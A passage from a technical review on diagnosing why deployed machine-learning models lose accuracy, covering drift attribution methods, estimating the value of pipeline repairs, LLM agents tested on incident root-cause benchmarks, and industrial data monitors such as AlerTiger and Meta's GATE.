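The method found the right type of change each time, but it did not identify education as the missing feature. The researchers knew education was missing because they had removed it. An ordinary team would have had to guess. In the last case, the method attributed most of the loss to rare or unseen cases. The paper's guide calls for collecting new data in this situation, yet reweighting the old data worked very well. Cai and colleagues concede that the line between the two kinds of feature change can be somewhat arbitrary.

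They also examined a satellite-image classifier trained with a popular technique that makes old and new images look alike inside the network. Compared with ordinary training, the loss from changed features fell from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the loss from changed outcomes rose from zero to 5.3. A drift monitor on the network's internal numbers would probably have shown an improvement, although the classifier was hardly any better on new images.

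The method works for average errors but not for measures such as the F1 score, and it fails if the old and new cases have nothing in common. It also treats all customers together. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for subgroups whose predictions have become unacceptably worse, and then for a smaller set of variables that could explain the decline.

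### A failed join gets the wrong explanation

All these calculations assume the recorded features are correct. In the earlier example, a failed join recorded 100 active customers as silent and raised the number of mistakes from 85 to 175. Shapley values attribute 49 of the 90 extra mistakes to an increase in silent customers and the other 41 to a change in how silent customers behave, although neither change happened.

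The arithmetic is correct, and the two parts add up to exactly 90. They would do so for any list of causes, because Shapley values always divide up the whole change. If the true cause isn't on the list, the method assigns its share to the causes that are. Zhang and colleagues state the assumption that all relevant variables are observed, but the team can't observe customers' real listening after a failed join. A team that trusted these figures might well retrain the model instead of repairing the join.

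### Pairing new cases with old ones

In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) assume that the features have changed but the true outcomes have not. This assumption suits a pipeline fault. Their method needs the model, labelled old data and unlabelled new data, but no causal graph.

The method uses *optimal transport*, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another, to pair new rows with old ones so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. Suppose a new row has 0 plays, age 34 and a prepaid card, and its partner is an old customer with the same age and card type who played 40 songs and stayed. The new row inherits the label "stayed", so the model's prediction that this customer will leave counts as a mistake. The method then restores the old feature values in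 different combinations and computes Shapley values to divide the blame among the features. Restoring the 40 plays corrects the prediction and restoring the age or card changes nothing, so the method attributes the whole mistake to the play count.

Decker and colleagues damaged four sets of small images in eight ways, such as adding fog or speckles, and checked whether the pixels their method identified as the cause were the ones whose damage had reduced the model's performance. The correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.82. It was usually close to zero for a common shortcut that selects any feature that is both important to the model and has drifted. More than 85% of the inherited labels were correct. In another test, a model trained only on male voices had to recognise digits spoken by women. As the share of women rose, the method increasingly identified the frequencies that distinguish male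 from female voices as the cause.

Their test closest to a feature pipeline was much less successful. They took four tabular datasets, deleted 25% of the values in one column, and filled the gaps with the column's average. The correlation between the blame and the real harm was between 0.03 and 0.12 in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and 0.43 in the other. They emphasise that these results beat the existing shortcuts, and they mostly did, but a correlation of 0.05 is of little practical use. One reason may be that the pairing is never exact, so an undamaged row gets a slightly different partner and the difference looks like a shift.

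The assumption about outcomes is also risky. In the churn simulation by Leest and colleagues, optimal transport's estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.05 after a failed join, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. When customers had actually become less active, it was off by 0.41, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change, because the method gave the newly inactive customers the labels of active ones, who seldom leave. Importance weighting did well in this second case and badly after the failed join. To choose between the two methods, a team would have to know whether the pipeline or the population had changed, which is a large part of what it wants to find out. When both changed at once, both methods did worse than assuming no change.

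### Putting the pipeline and the outside world in one diagram

A graph that includes the pipeline could in principle avoid the wrong explanation of the failed join. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose such a graph for a company that sends special offers to customers at risk of leaving. It contains three kinds of variable:

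- data that the system produces, such as activity features, churn scores and decisions to send an offer;
- conditions that affect how the system produces them, such as the age of a table, parsing errors or the model version;
- facts about the outside world, such as customers' real activity and the quality of the service.

A map of everything would be unreadable, so it is divided into views. Suppose the ranking of offers shifts. An overview of the whole system attributes the shift to the activity features, so the alert goes to the data team. The team then checks a detailed view of the data pipeline, which includes the age of each table and the number of parsing errors. If one of these explains the shift, the team has found the cause. If the change was already present in the data that entered the pipeline, the team turns to a view of the outside world and checks whether an event such as a service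 outage could explain it.

The search can also end without an answer. If real activity seems to have changed and nothing known explains it, the cause may be a recent product change missing from the map, or a pipeline fault that nobody measures. The proposal rightly allows for this result instead of forcing the blame onto a listed cause.

The maps are still a proposal. The paper presents illustrative scenarios and a research agenda, but doesn't measure how often a map leads to the right cause or how long one takes to build. Tools such as dbt can generate much of the pipeline view automatically, but somebody has to draw the view of the outside world and keep it up to date. The maps also rely on existing attribution methods for the calculations, so they have the same problems with wrong graphs and missing variables.

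### Agents that investigate incidents

A language-model agent can run queries, open logs and follow dependencies over many steps before it names a cause. It can look up much of the causal structure as it goes, so it doesn't need a complete causal graph at the start.

Most tests use *microservices*, the small cooperating programs that make up a large online service. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the best model solved about 11% of the 335 real failures in OpenRCA, an early benchmark. Scores on more recent tests are far higher. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) tested eleven models on 754 cases covering 57 types of fault in two systems, and the best accuracy was 78% in one system and 68% in the other. These cases differ from OpenRCA's, so the difference in scores isn't a reliable measure of progress.

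An agent can also name the right cause without establishing it. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, GPT-5, which is no longer a current model, did this in about 30% of cases. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examines 5,000 investigations and finds that agents often locate the faulty service but can't reconstruct how the fault spread. In failed investigations, agents tended to stray from the affected services or leave decisive evidence unused. A prototype designed around these mistakes raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all fourteen set-ups tested, so better procedures may help a lot even without better models.

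Agents' diagnoses can also vary between runs. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can find the faulty lines of code behind 120 real incidents. Even a leading agent's diagnoses were unreliable from run to run on 19% of the incidents, and on 29% of the incidents with vague reports and no internal error trace. Silent data faults usually resemble this second group, since nothing has crashed.

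In *DataTrace* (November 2026), the closest test to a feature pipeline, Kwok, Lin and Luo planted faults in 83 working data environments, including wrong join keys, renamed columns, duplicate rows and late records. In one case, a date error makes a table serve the previous day's exchange rates. The wrong rates pass through the payments and revenue tables without any job failing or any error appearing, and a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million.

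Seven commercial models found the right cause in 48% of cases on average. Kwok and colleagues also checked whether each agent had inspected at least half of the objects on an accepted path from the fault to the symptom. In the exchange-rate case, an agent that read only the dashboard figure and the build log before naming the right table would fail this check. On average, 18% of a model's correct answers failed it. That figure may be slightly too high, because an agent can reach the right answer by a valid route that is missing from the benchmark's accepted paths. When Kwok and colleagues trained an agent to gather evidence, its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%.

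These tests use the right kinds of fault, but the faults end in a wrong table or dashboard, and none of the tests follows a stale feature through to a model's scores. The exchange-rate case is also easier than a drift alert in one respect, because the agent knows what revenue should have been, whereas nobody knows what the churn team's average score should be this week.

Every DataTrace case also contains exactly one fault. When harmful faults are rare, they cause few of the drift alerts, and an agent that has only seen cases with a fault might well blame a table that has nothing wrong with it. To test this, a benchmark would have to include cases where the customers had changed and the right answer was that nothing in the pipeline was broken.

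### What a team has when the alert fires

| Method | Causal graph | New labels | What it blames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budhathoki and colleagues | Yes | Only to explain a change in outcomes | Mechanisms that changed the data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Mechanisms that changed the error |
| Cai and colleagues | No | Yes | Changed features or changed outcomes |
| Decker and colleagues | No | No | Individual features |

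If an alert fires at the churn service on 1 June, the team can't use the methods of Zhang and colleagues or Cai and colleagues until labels arrive in July. The obstacle is the delay rather than the number of labels, since Zhang and colleagues managed with 250 patients. A bank that can label a few hundred card payments within days could use either method much sooner. For churn, the methods are better suited to a later review, where they could help the team decide whether to retrain.

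The graph is also often missing, as it was for most of the teams in the focus groups. Decker and colleagues' method needs neither a graph nor new labels, but it assumes that the outcomes haven't changed, which the team can't check on 1 June.

The pipeline's own records are therefore the most useful evidence on the day of an alert, whether an engineer or an agent reads them. A table's timestamp can show that a feature is stale without any attribution. But companies often keep such records apart from their monitoring. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools and processes for overseeing live models and found that they rarely connect signals from the running system with records of where its data and models came from. Although a team can obtain labels and draw a graph after the alert, it can't go back to save the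 feature values that the model received on 1 June or record whether each join found a match.

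## Experiments on which fault is worth repairing

A team that searches its pipeline's records after an alert may find several faults. The churn team might learn that a profile join fails for a third of its customers, that the listening figures are eight days old and that payments now arrive in cents. The team has to choose which fault to repair first, but the records don't show how much each one harms the predictions. Leest and colleagues propose a way to estimate that harm before the labels arrive.

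In the churn simulations by Leest and colleagues described earlier, importance weighting gave misleading results after a failed join, and optimal transport did so after a real change in listening. When both events happened together, as they easily could in a live service, both methods did worse than assuming no change. The researchers therefore model the customers and the pipeline separately.

### Replaying today's faults on older customers

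The method takes earlier customers whose outcomes are known, damages their features the way the pipeline is damaging features today, and runs the model on them. In a small example, three of five current customers have no recorded age, and the pipeline has filled in 33 for each. The method picks earlier customers at random at the same 60% rate and changes their ages to 33. It also weights the earlier customers to resemble today's in country and listening activity, so a fairly inactive German customer counts 1.65 times and a very active Dutch one 0.55 times. The weighted results estimate how well the model is doing now.

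To value a repair, the team runs the test again with that one fault removed. The *repair gain* is the improvement in performance from repairing one fault while the customers and all the other faults stay as they are today:

τ = V(G_now, M_now with fault j repaired) − V(G_now, M_now)

Here V is a performance measure such as accuracy, G_now is the current population and M_now is the current state of the pipeline. "Repaired" means returned to its state in the reference window, so the test can't measure the benefit of repairing a training-serving skew that has existed since launch.

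The mix of customers matters because the same repair can prevent more mistakes for some customers than for others. Suppose a failed join makes 100 active customers look silent to the simple model, which predicts that only silent customers will leave. If all 100 pay by direct debit and 2% of active direct-debit customers leave, repairing the join cuts the mistakes from 98 to 2, preventing 96. If all 100 are prepaid customers and 20% of active prepaid customers leave, the repair prevents only 60. With nine direct-debit customers for every prepaid one, as in the older data, it would prevent about 92 mistakes. If the two groups are now equally common, it would prevent 78.

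Unlike Shapley values, repair gains don't have to add up to the total loss. Suppose a customer's profile is missing and her payment code is wrong, and either fault alone would spoil the prediction. Shapley values would assign half the loss to each fault, but repairing only one would not improve the prediction. The repair gain is therefore more useful to a team deciding what to do first.

### Six faults and how to reproduce them

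Leest and colleagues give a recipe for each of six common faults.

| Fault | What the team must log | How the test reproduces it on older data |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Whether the value was missing before the pipeline filled the gap | Delete values at today's rate and fill the gaps in the same way |
| Failed join | Whether the join found a match for each row | Delete all the features from that table together, at today's rate |
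| Stale snapshot | The age of the snapshot used for each prediction | Substitute an older stored snapshot |
| Event lag | How far behind the processing of events was at each prediction | Drop the latest events and recompute the features |
| Changed mapping | The source value next to the resulting feature | Learn what each source value turns into today and apply that to the older source values |
| Workflow update | The source values and the code version that processed each row | Assign versions in today's proportions and apply each version's mapping |

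A missing value has to be logged before the pipeline fills it in, because afterwards a filled-in age of 33 looks the same as a recorded one. A failed join also leaves the age missing, so the recipe counts missing ages only among customers whose join succeeded. Otherwise it would reproduce the same missing ages twice.

The last two recipes don't require access to the code. If payment code 7 used to mean "prepaid" and now means "direct debit", the logged pairs show the change, and the test can apply the new meaning to earlier customers with code 7. The test needs the version number during a gradual rollout, when old and new code process different customers on the same day.

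The weights should use only features that no known fault has affected. If a join fails for some customers, the team can still use the joined features for the rest, but this assumes that the failures were random. If the join failed mainly for people who had updated the app, the remaining customers would not represent all customers.

### The stale snapshot, step by step

In the running example, the listening job failed on 25 May, so on 1 June the model was still reading figures from 24 May. The test would go as follows:

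1. The service logs the age of the listening snapshot with every prediction. On 1 June it is eight days.
2. The team compares recent ages with those in the reference window, matching each day of the week with the same day. With a weekly refresh, for example, even a healthy snapshot is older on some days than on others.
3. It takes an older prediction whose outcome is known, such as one from 10 April, and draws an age at random from those logged recently on the same weekday. Suppose it draws eight days.
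4. It replaces that customer's listening figures with those in the stored snapshot from 2 April. Her age, country and payment details stay the same.
5. It does this for all the older predictions, then weights the customers to match today's in age, country and payment details. It can't use listening for the weights because today's listening figures are stale.
6. It runs the model on the stale and the original figures and compares both sets of predictions with the known outcomes. The weighted difference in performance is the estimated repair gain.

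A customer who stopped playing music on 3 April now looks active, just as the customer who stopped in late May did on 1 June. Random errors in the play counts would not reproduce this, because stale figures are most misleading for people whose habits have just changed. In a churn model, these people may be about to leave.

The test requires old snapshots, which a fast store can't supply if it keeps only the latest values. It also misses changes that the weights can't reflect, such as customers of the same age, country and payment type listening less than they did in April.

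### Errors in estimating current performance

Leest and colleagues introduced faults into real datasets whose populations already differed. They used the twelve public datasets of the TableShift benchmark, which splits each dataset into two populations by a variable such as region. In the mildest of five settings, the second population made up 40% of the reference data and 60% of the current data. In the most extreme, it made up none of the reference data and all of the current data. They also used three datasets in time order: KKBOX churn, New York taxi trips and LendingClub loans. They trained linear models, boosted trees and neural networks on each dataset.

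The experiments deleted one feature for half or all of the customers, or a group of features for a quarter or half of them. They also changed category codes, units and cut-offs. In the churn data, the listening snapshot stopped refreshing for one or two weeks, and in the taxi data, event processing fell behind twice a day by up to 10 or 20 minutes. The loan data had no event history, so stale features could not be tested there.

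The table gives the average error in estimating the *F1 score*, in points out of 100. F1 combines *precision* (P), the share of flagged customers who really leave, with *recall* (R), the share of leavers whom the model flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Fault and dataset | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Reproduce faults and population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data, TableShift | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
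| Missing data, churn | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Missing data, loans | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Stale snapshot, churn | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Changed mapping or update, TableShift | 4.5 | 3.7 | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| Changed mapping or update, churn | 11.3 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 7.6 |
| Changed mapping or update, loans | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Reproducing both the faults and the population gave the lowest error in 27 of 30 comparisons across datasets, kinds of fault and performance measures. Two of the three exceptions were the F1 scores for loans, where assuming no change did slightly better. The third was AUC for churn with a stale snapshot, where importance weighting had an error of 6.4 points, compared with 6.6 for reproducing both.

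These results are good compared with the alternatives, but an error of seven or eight points in the churn model's F1 is still large. The method did better on accuracy, with an error for churn of about three to four points, compared with about 13 points when assuming no change.

Which half of the method helped more depended on the dataset. In the churn data with missing values, weighting the customers alone cut the error in accuracy from 13.5 points to 4.5, reproducing the fault alone cut it only to 12.3, and doing both cut it to 3.0. For taxi trips with missing values, weighting alone removed about 7% of the error and reproducing the fault alone removed 63%. A team has good reason to do both because it can't know beforehand which will help more.

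### Errors in estimating the gain from a repair

The researchers could measure the true gain from each repair by running the model on the same current data with and without the planted fault. The table's values are again in F1 points.

| Fault and dataset | Average size of the true gain | Error without weighting for population | Error with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data, TableShift | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
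| Missing data, churn | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Stale snapshot, churn | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Changed mapping or update, TableShift | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Changed mapping or update, churn | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Weighting reduced the error in every combination of dataset, fault and measure. But for the stale snapshot, the typical error of 1.1 points is still large compared with the typical gain of 1.7 points. An estimate with that much error can probably distinguish a repair worth ten points from one worth a single point, but not rank two repairs of similar value.

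In one case, AUC for churn with a stale snapshot, the method was no more accurate than assuming that a repair gains nothing. The true gain averaged only 0.22 points, because a snapshot one or two weeks out of date had hardly affected how the model ranked customers. The estimate's error also averaged 0.22 points.

The estimates also got worse as the old and current populations moved further apart. A live team would not have the current labels yet, but adding them to the weights reduced the errors in the F1 and accuracy estimates, so part of the difference between the populations did not show up in the features.

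These experiments assume that the team has identified every fault. In a further test, Leest and colleagues planted four faults at once and gave the method information about only some of them. Its errors shrank as the information covered more of the faults. With information about at least one fault, it estimated current performance better than importance weighting did in every dataset and on every measure. Its estimates of repair gain were better than assuming no gain, even with information about only the fault under repair. A team therefore doesn't have to log everything for the method to be useful.

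### Twelve weeks of the churn model

To show how a team might use the estimates, Leest and colleagues followed a churn model through twelve weeks of past data. They added five faults that varied over time: missing ages, a failed profile join, a stale listening snapshot, a changed payment mapping and a change in monetary units. Each week, a statistical test flagged the faults that had become noticeable.

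In week 6, the profile join failed for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have gained little. Repairing the changed payment mapping had the largest gain, both estimated and measured. A team that ranked its alerts by the number of affected customers could easily have repaired the join first.

In week 9, correcting the monetary units was by far the most valuable repair. The method ranked it first but underestimated the gain. Without weighting for the current population, the method rated the same repair as slightly harmful, which might have led the team to leave the most damaging fault in place.

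Fixing the units was still the best repair in week 12, but replacing the stale listening snapshot with fresh data would have lowered F1, because the drop in recall outweighed the gain in precision. In a hypothetical example, 100 customers are about to leave. With stale data, the model flags 150 customers and 75 of them leave, so precision is 50%, recall is 75% and F1 is 0.60. With fresh data, it flags 100 customers and 57 of them leave, so precision rises to 57%, but recall falls to 57% and F1 falls to 0.57.

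This isn't a good reason to leave the data stale. The service might prefer the fresh figures if its discounts are expensive, or it could repair the snapshot and lower the threshold for an offer to catch more leavers. But a repair can change the balance between false alarms and missed leavers, so the team should check its decision rule at the same time.

The method also missed the worst drop of the twelve weeks, in week 8, when performance fell sharply but the estimate did not. The planted faults didn't cause the drop, which also occurred without them. The share of customers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before, for reasons that Leest and colleagues could not establish. If customers with the same features had become more likely to leave, no weighting of older customers could have revealed the drop. The team would have learned of it from the labels, 37 days later.

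### Large faults that did little harm

The failed join of week 6 is one planted fault in one model, but earlier experiments also found that the extent of a fault is a poor guide to its harm. *JENGA* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2021) describes a software library that deliberately damages a model's input data, usually before launch. It can delete, swap or rescale values, add noise or garble letters. The three researchers had seen such faults in real systems, including one where an engineer replaced missing ages with zeros and the model treated these people as toddlers.

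The library was tested on a model that predicts whether someone has a high income, by deleting between 1% and 99% of the values in one column at a time. Deleting people's class of employer had almost no effect, while deleting their marital status had the largest effect of the four columns tested. An alert based on the share of missing values would have been the same for both columns.

They also tested a set of automatic data checks on a model that predicts whether readers will find a video-game review helpful. They damaged the data in 250 random ways and counted a fall of more than 3% in AUC as harm. The checks flagged 88 harmful faults and 39 harmless ones. They ignored 75 harmless faults and missed the remaining 48, which were harmful. The checks flagged one column that had lost 93% of its values, although the loss did little harm. They missed rescaled star ratings, which did a lot of harm,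 because nobody had set a permitted range.

About 69% of those alerts pointed to real harm, but more than half of the planted faults were harmful. If harmful faults occurred on 2% of days, as in the earlier example, and the checks had the same hit and false-alarm rates, about 4% of alerts would point to real harm. The missed faults are more useful than this figure because the team can learn from each one which check to add.

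Ranking features by how much the model relies on them is also an unreliable way to choose what to repair. In *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile*, Maurino (2026) damaged the training data of models that predict whether a visitor to an online shop will buy something. Only 44 of 728 combinations of model, error and feature changed performance significantly and by more than 5% on average, although up to 80% of the values were wrong. Some of the 44 involved minor features, such as the month or whether it was a weekend. The choice of model mattered a great deal, since 34 of the 44 involved the same type of linear classifier.

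*Step-by-Step Data Cleaning Recommendations to Improve ML Prediction Accuracy* (Mohammed, Naumann and Harmouch, 2025) comes closest to measuring repair gain. Its system, COMET, adds a few more errors to a feature, measures how much worse the model gets, and extends the trend backwards to predict how much cleaning the feature would help. Its average errors in predicting F1 after a cleaning step ranged from 0.0007 to 0.05. Choosing which features to clean this way gave an F1 one to three points higher on average, depending on the model, than choosing them by importance or at random. In one example, partly cleaned data gave a higher F1 than fully cleaned data, much like the stale snapshot of week 12. But COMET needs labels for the dirty data and cleans the training data too, whereas the churn team has to estimate the value of repairs for a fixed model, using customers without labels.

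*JENGA* doesn't need current labels, but its users have to guess which faults will occur. The same is true of the related method in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* (2020), which adds typical errors to data in advance and trains a second model to recognise when performance has dropped. It worked in most of the cases tested, and it beat several alternatives even when the data contained errors that nobody had specified. However, it raises an alarm about the live data as a whole and doesn't estimate the value of a particular repair. Leest and colleagues instead reproduce the faults currently recorded in the pipeline's logs, at their current rates.

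### Faults that don't strike at random

In the main experiments of Leest and colleagues, missing values and failed joins affected customers at random, and the method reproduced them at random. Missing values in real data usually follow a pattern. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 1,100 incomplete columns in public census tables. In 91% of them, the other columns predicted very accurately which values were missing.

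Which values are missing can matter more than how many. When Zhu and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to delete values from up to 30% of the rows in a diabetes dataset, the model's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.36. Patterns that earlier researchers had designed by hand lowered it only to about 0.87. Because the experiment tested a worst case and damaged mainly the training data, it doesn't show how much an ordinary fault harms a live service.

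The churn team risks getting the repair gain wrong. In the example with two payment types, a join that fails at random for 100 active customers causes 78 extra mistakes, compared with 60 if it fails only for prepaid customers. The team could correct for this by reproducing the failures separately for each payment type, and Leest and colleagues suggest further work on such recipes.

A log can also be misread. Every subscriber should have a row in the profile table, so a profile join without a match is a fault. But a customer without a match in the play records may have a broken ID or may have played nothing. A team that counted all such customers as failed joins would mistake a real fall in listening for a pipeline fault and overestimate the gain from a repair. The experiments withheld some faults from the method but never gave it a wrong one, so they don't show how much damage such a mistake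 would do.

The pipelines in these tests were also much simpler than many real ones, with only a few steps between the source data and the model. In the focus groups, one team took two weeks to trace a changed setting through several stages. A recipe for that fault would have to reproduce its effect at every stage, and the team could have written one only after finding the setting.

Nobody has yet tried the method on a live service with real faults. Leest and colleagues note that feature stores and workflow tools already record much of the necessary information, but someone still has to write a recipe for each fault and keep it up to date as the pipeline changes. They leave open how much work this takes and how much computing the tests would need.

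## Monitoring systems in live use

Many companies already run monitoring software on their live models, but few have published evidence that its alerts are right. For their November 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues collected 94 sources, of which 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Even the 45 show some sign of real-world use, because the review excluded anything without it.

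Most of the systems without an evaluation are described on product websites. The review counts 54 approaches and tools described outside academic publications, of which 42 have no evaluation and one has a live evaluation. Of the 24 described in academic publications, only three have no evaluation and eight have a live one. So researchers usually test their systems, while companies seldom publish tests of the products they sell. One vendor claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another that it has monitored more than 10 billion predictions. Such figures may show that customers find a product useful, but they don't measure how many of its alerts point to a real problem.

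*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes a cloud service as detecting several kinds of drift in real time, including concept drift. But a monitor can confirm concept drift only when outcomes arrive, which would take 37 days for the churn service.

### AlerTiger at LinkedIn

Naveed and colleagues cite four of the nine live evaluations as examples. One concerns a filter for harmful requests to a chatbot, which has little to do with stale features. The strongest for this purpose is probably *AlerTiger* (2023), which describes a system at LinkedIn that works in four steps:

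1. It calculates statistics about each model's health, such as summaries of its features.
2. A neural network, trained on labelled examples of past problems, examines the history of each statistic separately and flags unusual values.
3. The system groups the flagged values by model and filters out those that seem unimportant.
4. It sends the model's owners a report to help them find and fix the problem.

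In LinkedIn's comparison with five standard forecasting methods, AlerTiger caught every real problem, and 47% of its alerts were correct. Prophet, a widely used forecasting tool, also caught every problem, and 44% of its alerts were correct. All the published percentages would fit a test with only 16 real problems, in which AlerTiger raised 34 alerts and Prophet 36. If so, Prophet raised only two more false alarms than AlerTiger. The difference in speed is more convincing. AlerTiger took 35 minutes and Prophet 14 hours, which matters to a company with many models to check every day.

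Health Assurance, an older LinkedIn platform, served more than 250 models with an average precision of 60%. That precision doesn't make it the better system, because a monitor can raise its precision by firing only in obvious cases, and the 60% was reported without a figure for missed problems.

### Google's schema checks

Google's system is older and simpler. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, report that hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day. The system learns a *schema*, a list of rules that describe normal data, and checks every new batch against it. The rules cover things like the type of each value, whether it may be missing and what range it should fall in. For the churn service, they might look like this:

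| Feature | Learned rule | A fault it would catch | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Whole number from 13 to 110 | The text "unknown" | A failed join that fills in 33 |
| Payment type | One of five codes | A sixth code | A code that changes its meaning |
| Amount paid | Between 0 and 200 | Payments recorded in cents | Prices in the wrong currency |
| Plays last week | Zero or more, never missing | An empty column | A failed join that records zero plays |

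Data can break a rule and still be correct. The sixth payment code may be an error or a new way to pay, so somebody has to decide whether to repair the data or extend the schema. The rules also have to be fairly loose to avoid constant alerts, so they can miss errors. If the only rule for payments were that they can't be negative, the amounts in cents would pass.

The system also compares training data with serving data, which can expose faults that break no rule, such as the mismatched account balances at Varo.

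Zinkevich and colleagues list early detection of errors, better models and saved engineering time among the benefits at Google. Wide use is good evidence that teams find the checks practical and worth keeping, but it doesn't measure alert precision. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, already had schema checks, but its models still suffered from many data faults. Engineers also had to list the features and rules for their own pipelines, which became too much work as the data changed and people left.

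### How GATE compares one day with another

Shankar, who led the interviews with 18 engineers, worked on this problem during an internship at Meta. Meta had first encouraged its engineers to set an alert for any feature whose share of non-missing values fell by more than 30%. According to Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, this produced so many false alarms that engineers silenced the alerts and eventually gave up on the method. The replacement, GATE, judges a whole day of data at once:

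1. It summarises each feature by six numbers: the share of rows with a value, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of distinct values, the share taken by the most common value, and the distance between today's distribution and yesterday's.
2. It converts each number into a z-score, z = (today − average of the last seven days) / standard deviation over those days, and ignores the sign.
3. It puts features into groups whose summaries tend to move together, such as the many features that count plays over different periods.
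4. It averages the z-scores within each group. With 50 groups and six statistics, a day becomes a list of 300 numbers.
5. It measures how far today's list is from the most similar earlier days, leaving out days with known failures. If the average distance is above a threshold, it raises an alert.

Step 5 is meant to prevent alerts about ordinary weekly patterns. Suppose the churn service's customers play five songs on each weekday and eight on each weekend day. The song count then has a z-score of about 1.6 every Saturday, as do most other listening features. A monitor that compared Saturday with an average day would detect many high features at once. GATE also compares each Saturday with earlier Saturdays, which have nearly the same list, so the distance is small.

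The grouping in steps 3 and 4 prevents one odd feature from setting off an alert. Suppose a group has 40 listening features, and their average absolute z-score on a normal day is 0.8. If one feature's z-score jumps to 6 by chance, the group's average rises only to 0.93. If a failed job moves all 40 z-scores to 4, the average rises to 4. But grouping also dilutes a real fault in one feature. Shankar and colleagues write that an engineering bug typically breaks a single feature, so the grouping may hide some of the faults that engineers most want to find. The compromise is reasonable if a model with tens of thousands of features can usually do without one of them.

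After an alert, GATE lists the groups with the highest z-scores and the most unusual features in each. This list is more useful to an engineer than a warning that some abstract combination of 10,000 features has changed.

### Two months of data from Instagram

The researchers tested GATE on two recommender pipelines at Instagram, with about a month of data from each and at least 20,000 features. The conference version of the paper, *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), leaves out the names Meta and Instagram but gives the results in detail. A day counted as a failure if the model's prediction error rose, its calibration was poor, or clicks fell, in each case beyond a set limit. The researchers tried three sets of limits.

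| Limits | Failure days, first pipeline | Failure days, second pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 33% | 59% |
| Middle | 23% | 47% |
| Highest | 17% | 44% |

They compared GATE with an existing method that also summarises each day and looks for similar days, but treats each feature separately. For each method, they chose the alert threshold that would catch 90% of the failures and then measured precision. The best of the new methods, usually GATE, had 2.9 times the precision of the existing one on the first pipeline and 1.3 times on the second. The paper reports the average, a 2.1-fold gain. A large gain wasn't possible on the second pipeline because 59% of its days were failures. A monitor that alerts every day would be right 59% of the time, and even a perfect monitor would be only 1.7 times as precise.

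The paper shows GATE's precision only as bars in a chart, but the failure rates allow a rough estimate. If the existing method was no more precise than an alert every day, its precision was about 24% on the first pipeline and 50% on the second, averaged over the three sets of limits. GATE's precision would then have been around 70% and 65%, so about a third of its alerts would still have been false. If the existing method was more precise than that, GATE's precision was higher too.

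These results would probably not carry over to a pipeline that fails less often. Based on the rough figures for the first pipeline, GATE fired on about 12% of the good days. Shankar and colleagues write that most of the company's pipelines fail on fewer than one day in seven. If the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would be about 55% in a pipeline that fails one day in seven, and about 13% in the earlier example with harmful faults on 2% of days.

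The test is also small. With the highest limits, the first pipeline had only about five failure days, so GATE had to catch all five to reach 90%, and one more false alarm would have noticeably changed the result. The researchers already knew the failures when they chose the thresholds, which a team monitoring a live pipeline would not. Some failures may not have been caused by bad data, because clicks can also fall when people lose interest.

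Shankar and colleagues report that GATE reduced alert fatigue for the engineers on call, but they don't count the alerts before and after. They describe one diagnosis, in which engineers had searched for several days before the feature names in GATE's most unusual group pointed them to a bug in the app's sound. This may well be the broken-audio incident that Shankar and Parameswaran describe. If so, it shouldn't count as a second success.

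GATE needs at least a week of data before its alerts are informative. Its z-scores compare each day only with the previous seven, so if a fault lasts longer than that, the faulty days become the reference and the data look normal again.

### When to block a new model

Meta wanted GATE mainly to check retrained models before release. Automatic jobs retrain each model several times a week, and a new version replaces the old one if it predicts well on rows that the job held back from training. But those rows come from the same days as the training data, so if a fault has corrupted both, the new version can pass the test and then do badly in live use. GATE also requires the data to look healthy.

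Shankar and colleagues describe a trade-off in which blocking new versions too readily leaves an increasingly outdated model in service, while blocking them too rarely lets a broken model through. A model can also stay broken after engineers fix the fault that caused the problem. For example, a model that retrains while an app has no sound will do badly again once the sound is restored, because the new records no longer match what it learned.

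The paper doesn't measure the cost of either mistake, but a simple calculation shows how a team could weigh them. Let p be the probability that the data are really corrupted when an alert fires. H is the extra harm from releasing the broken model instead of keeping the old one, and S is the loss from keeping the old one when the new one would have been fine. Blocking is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × S, or p > S / (S + H)

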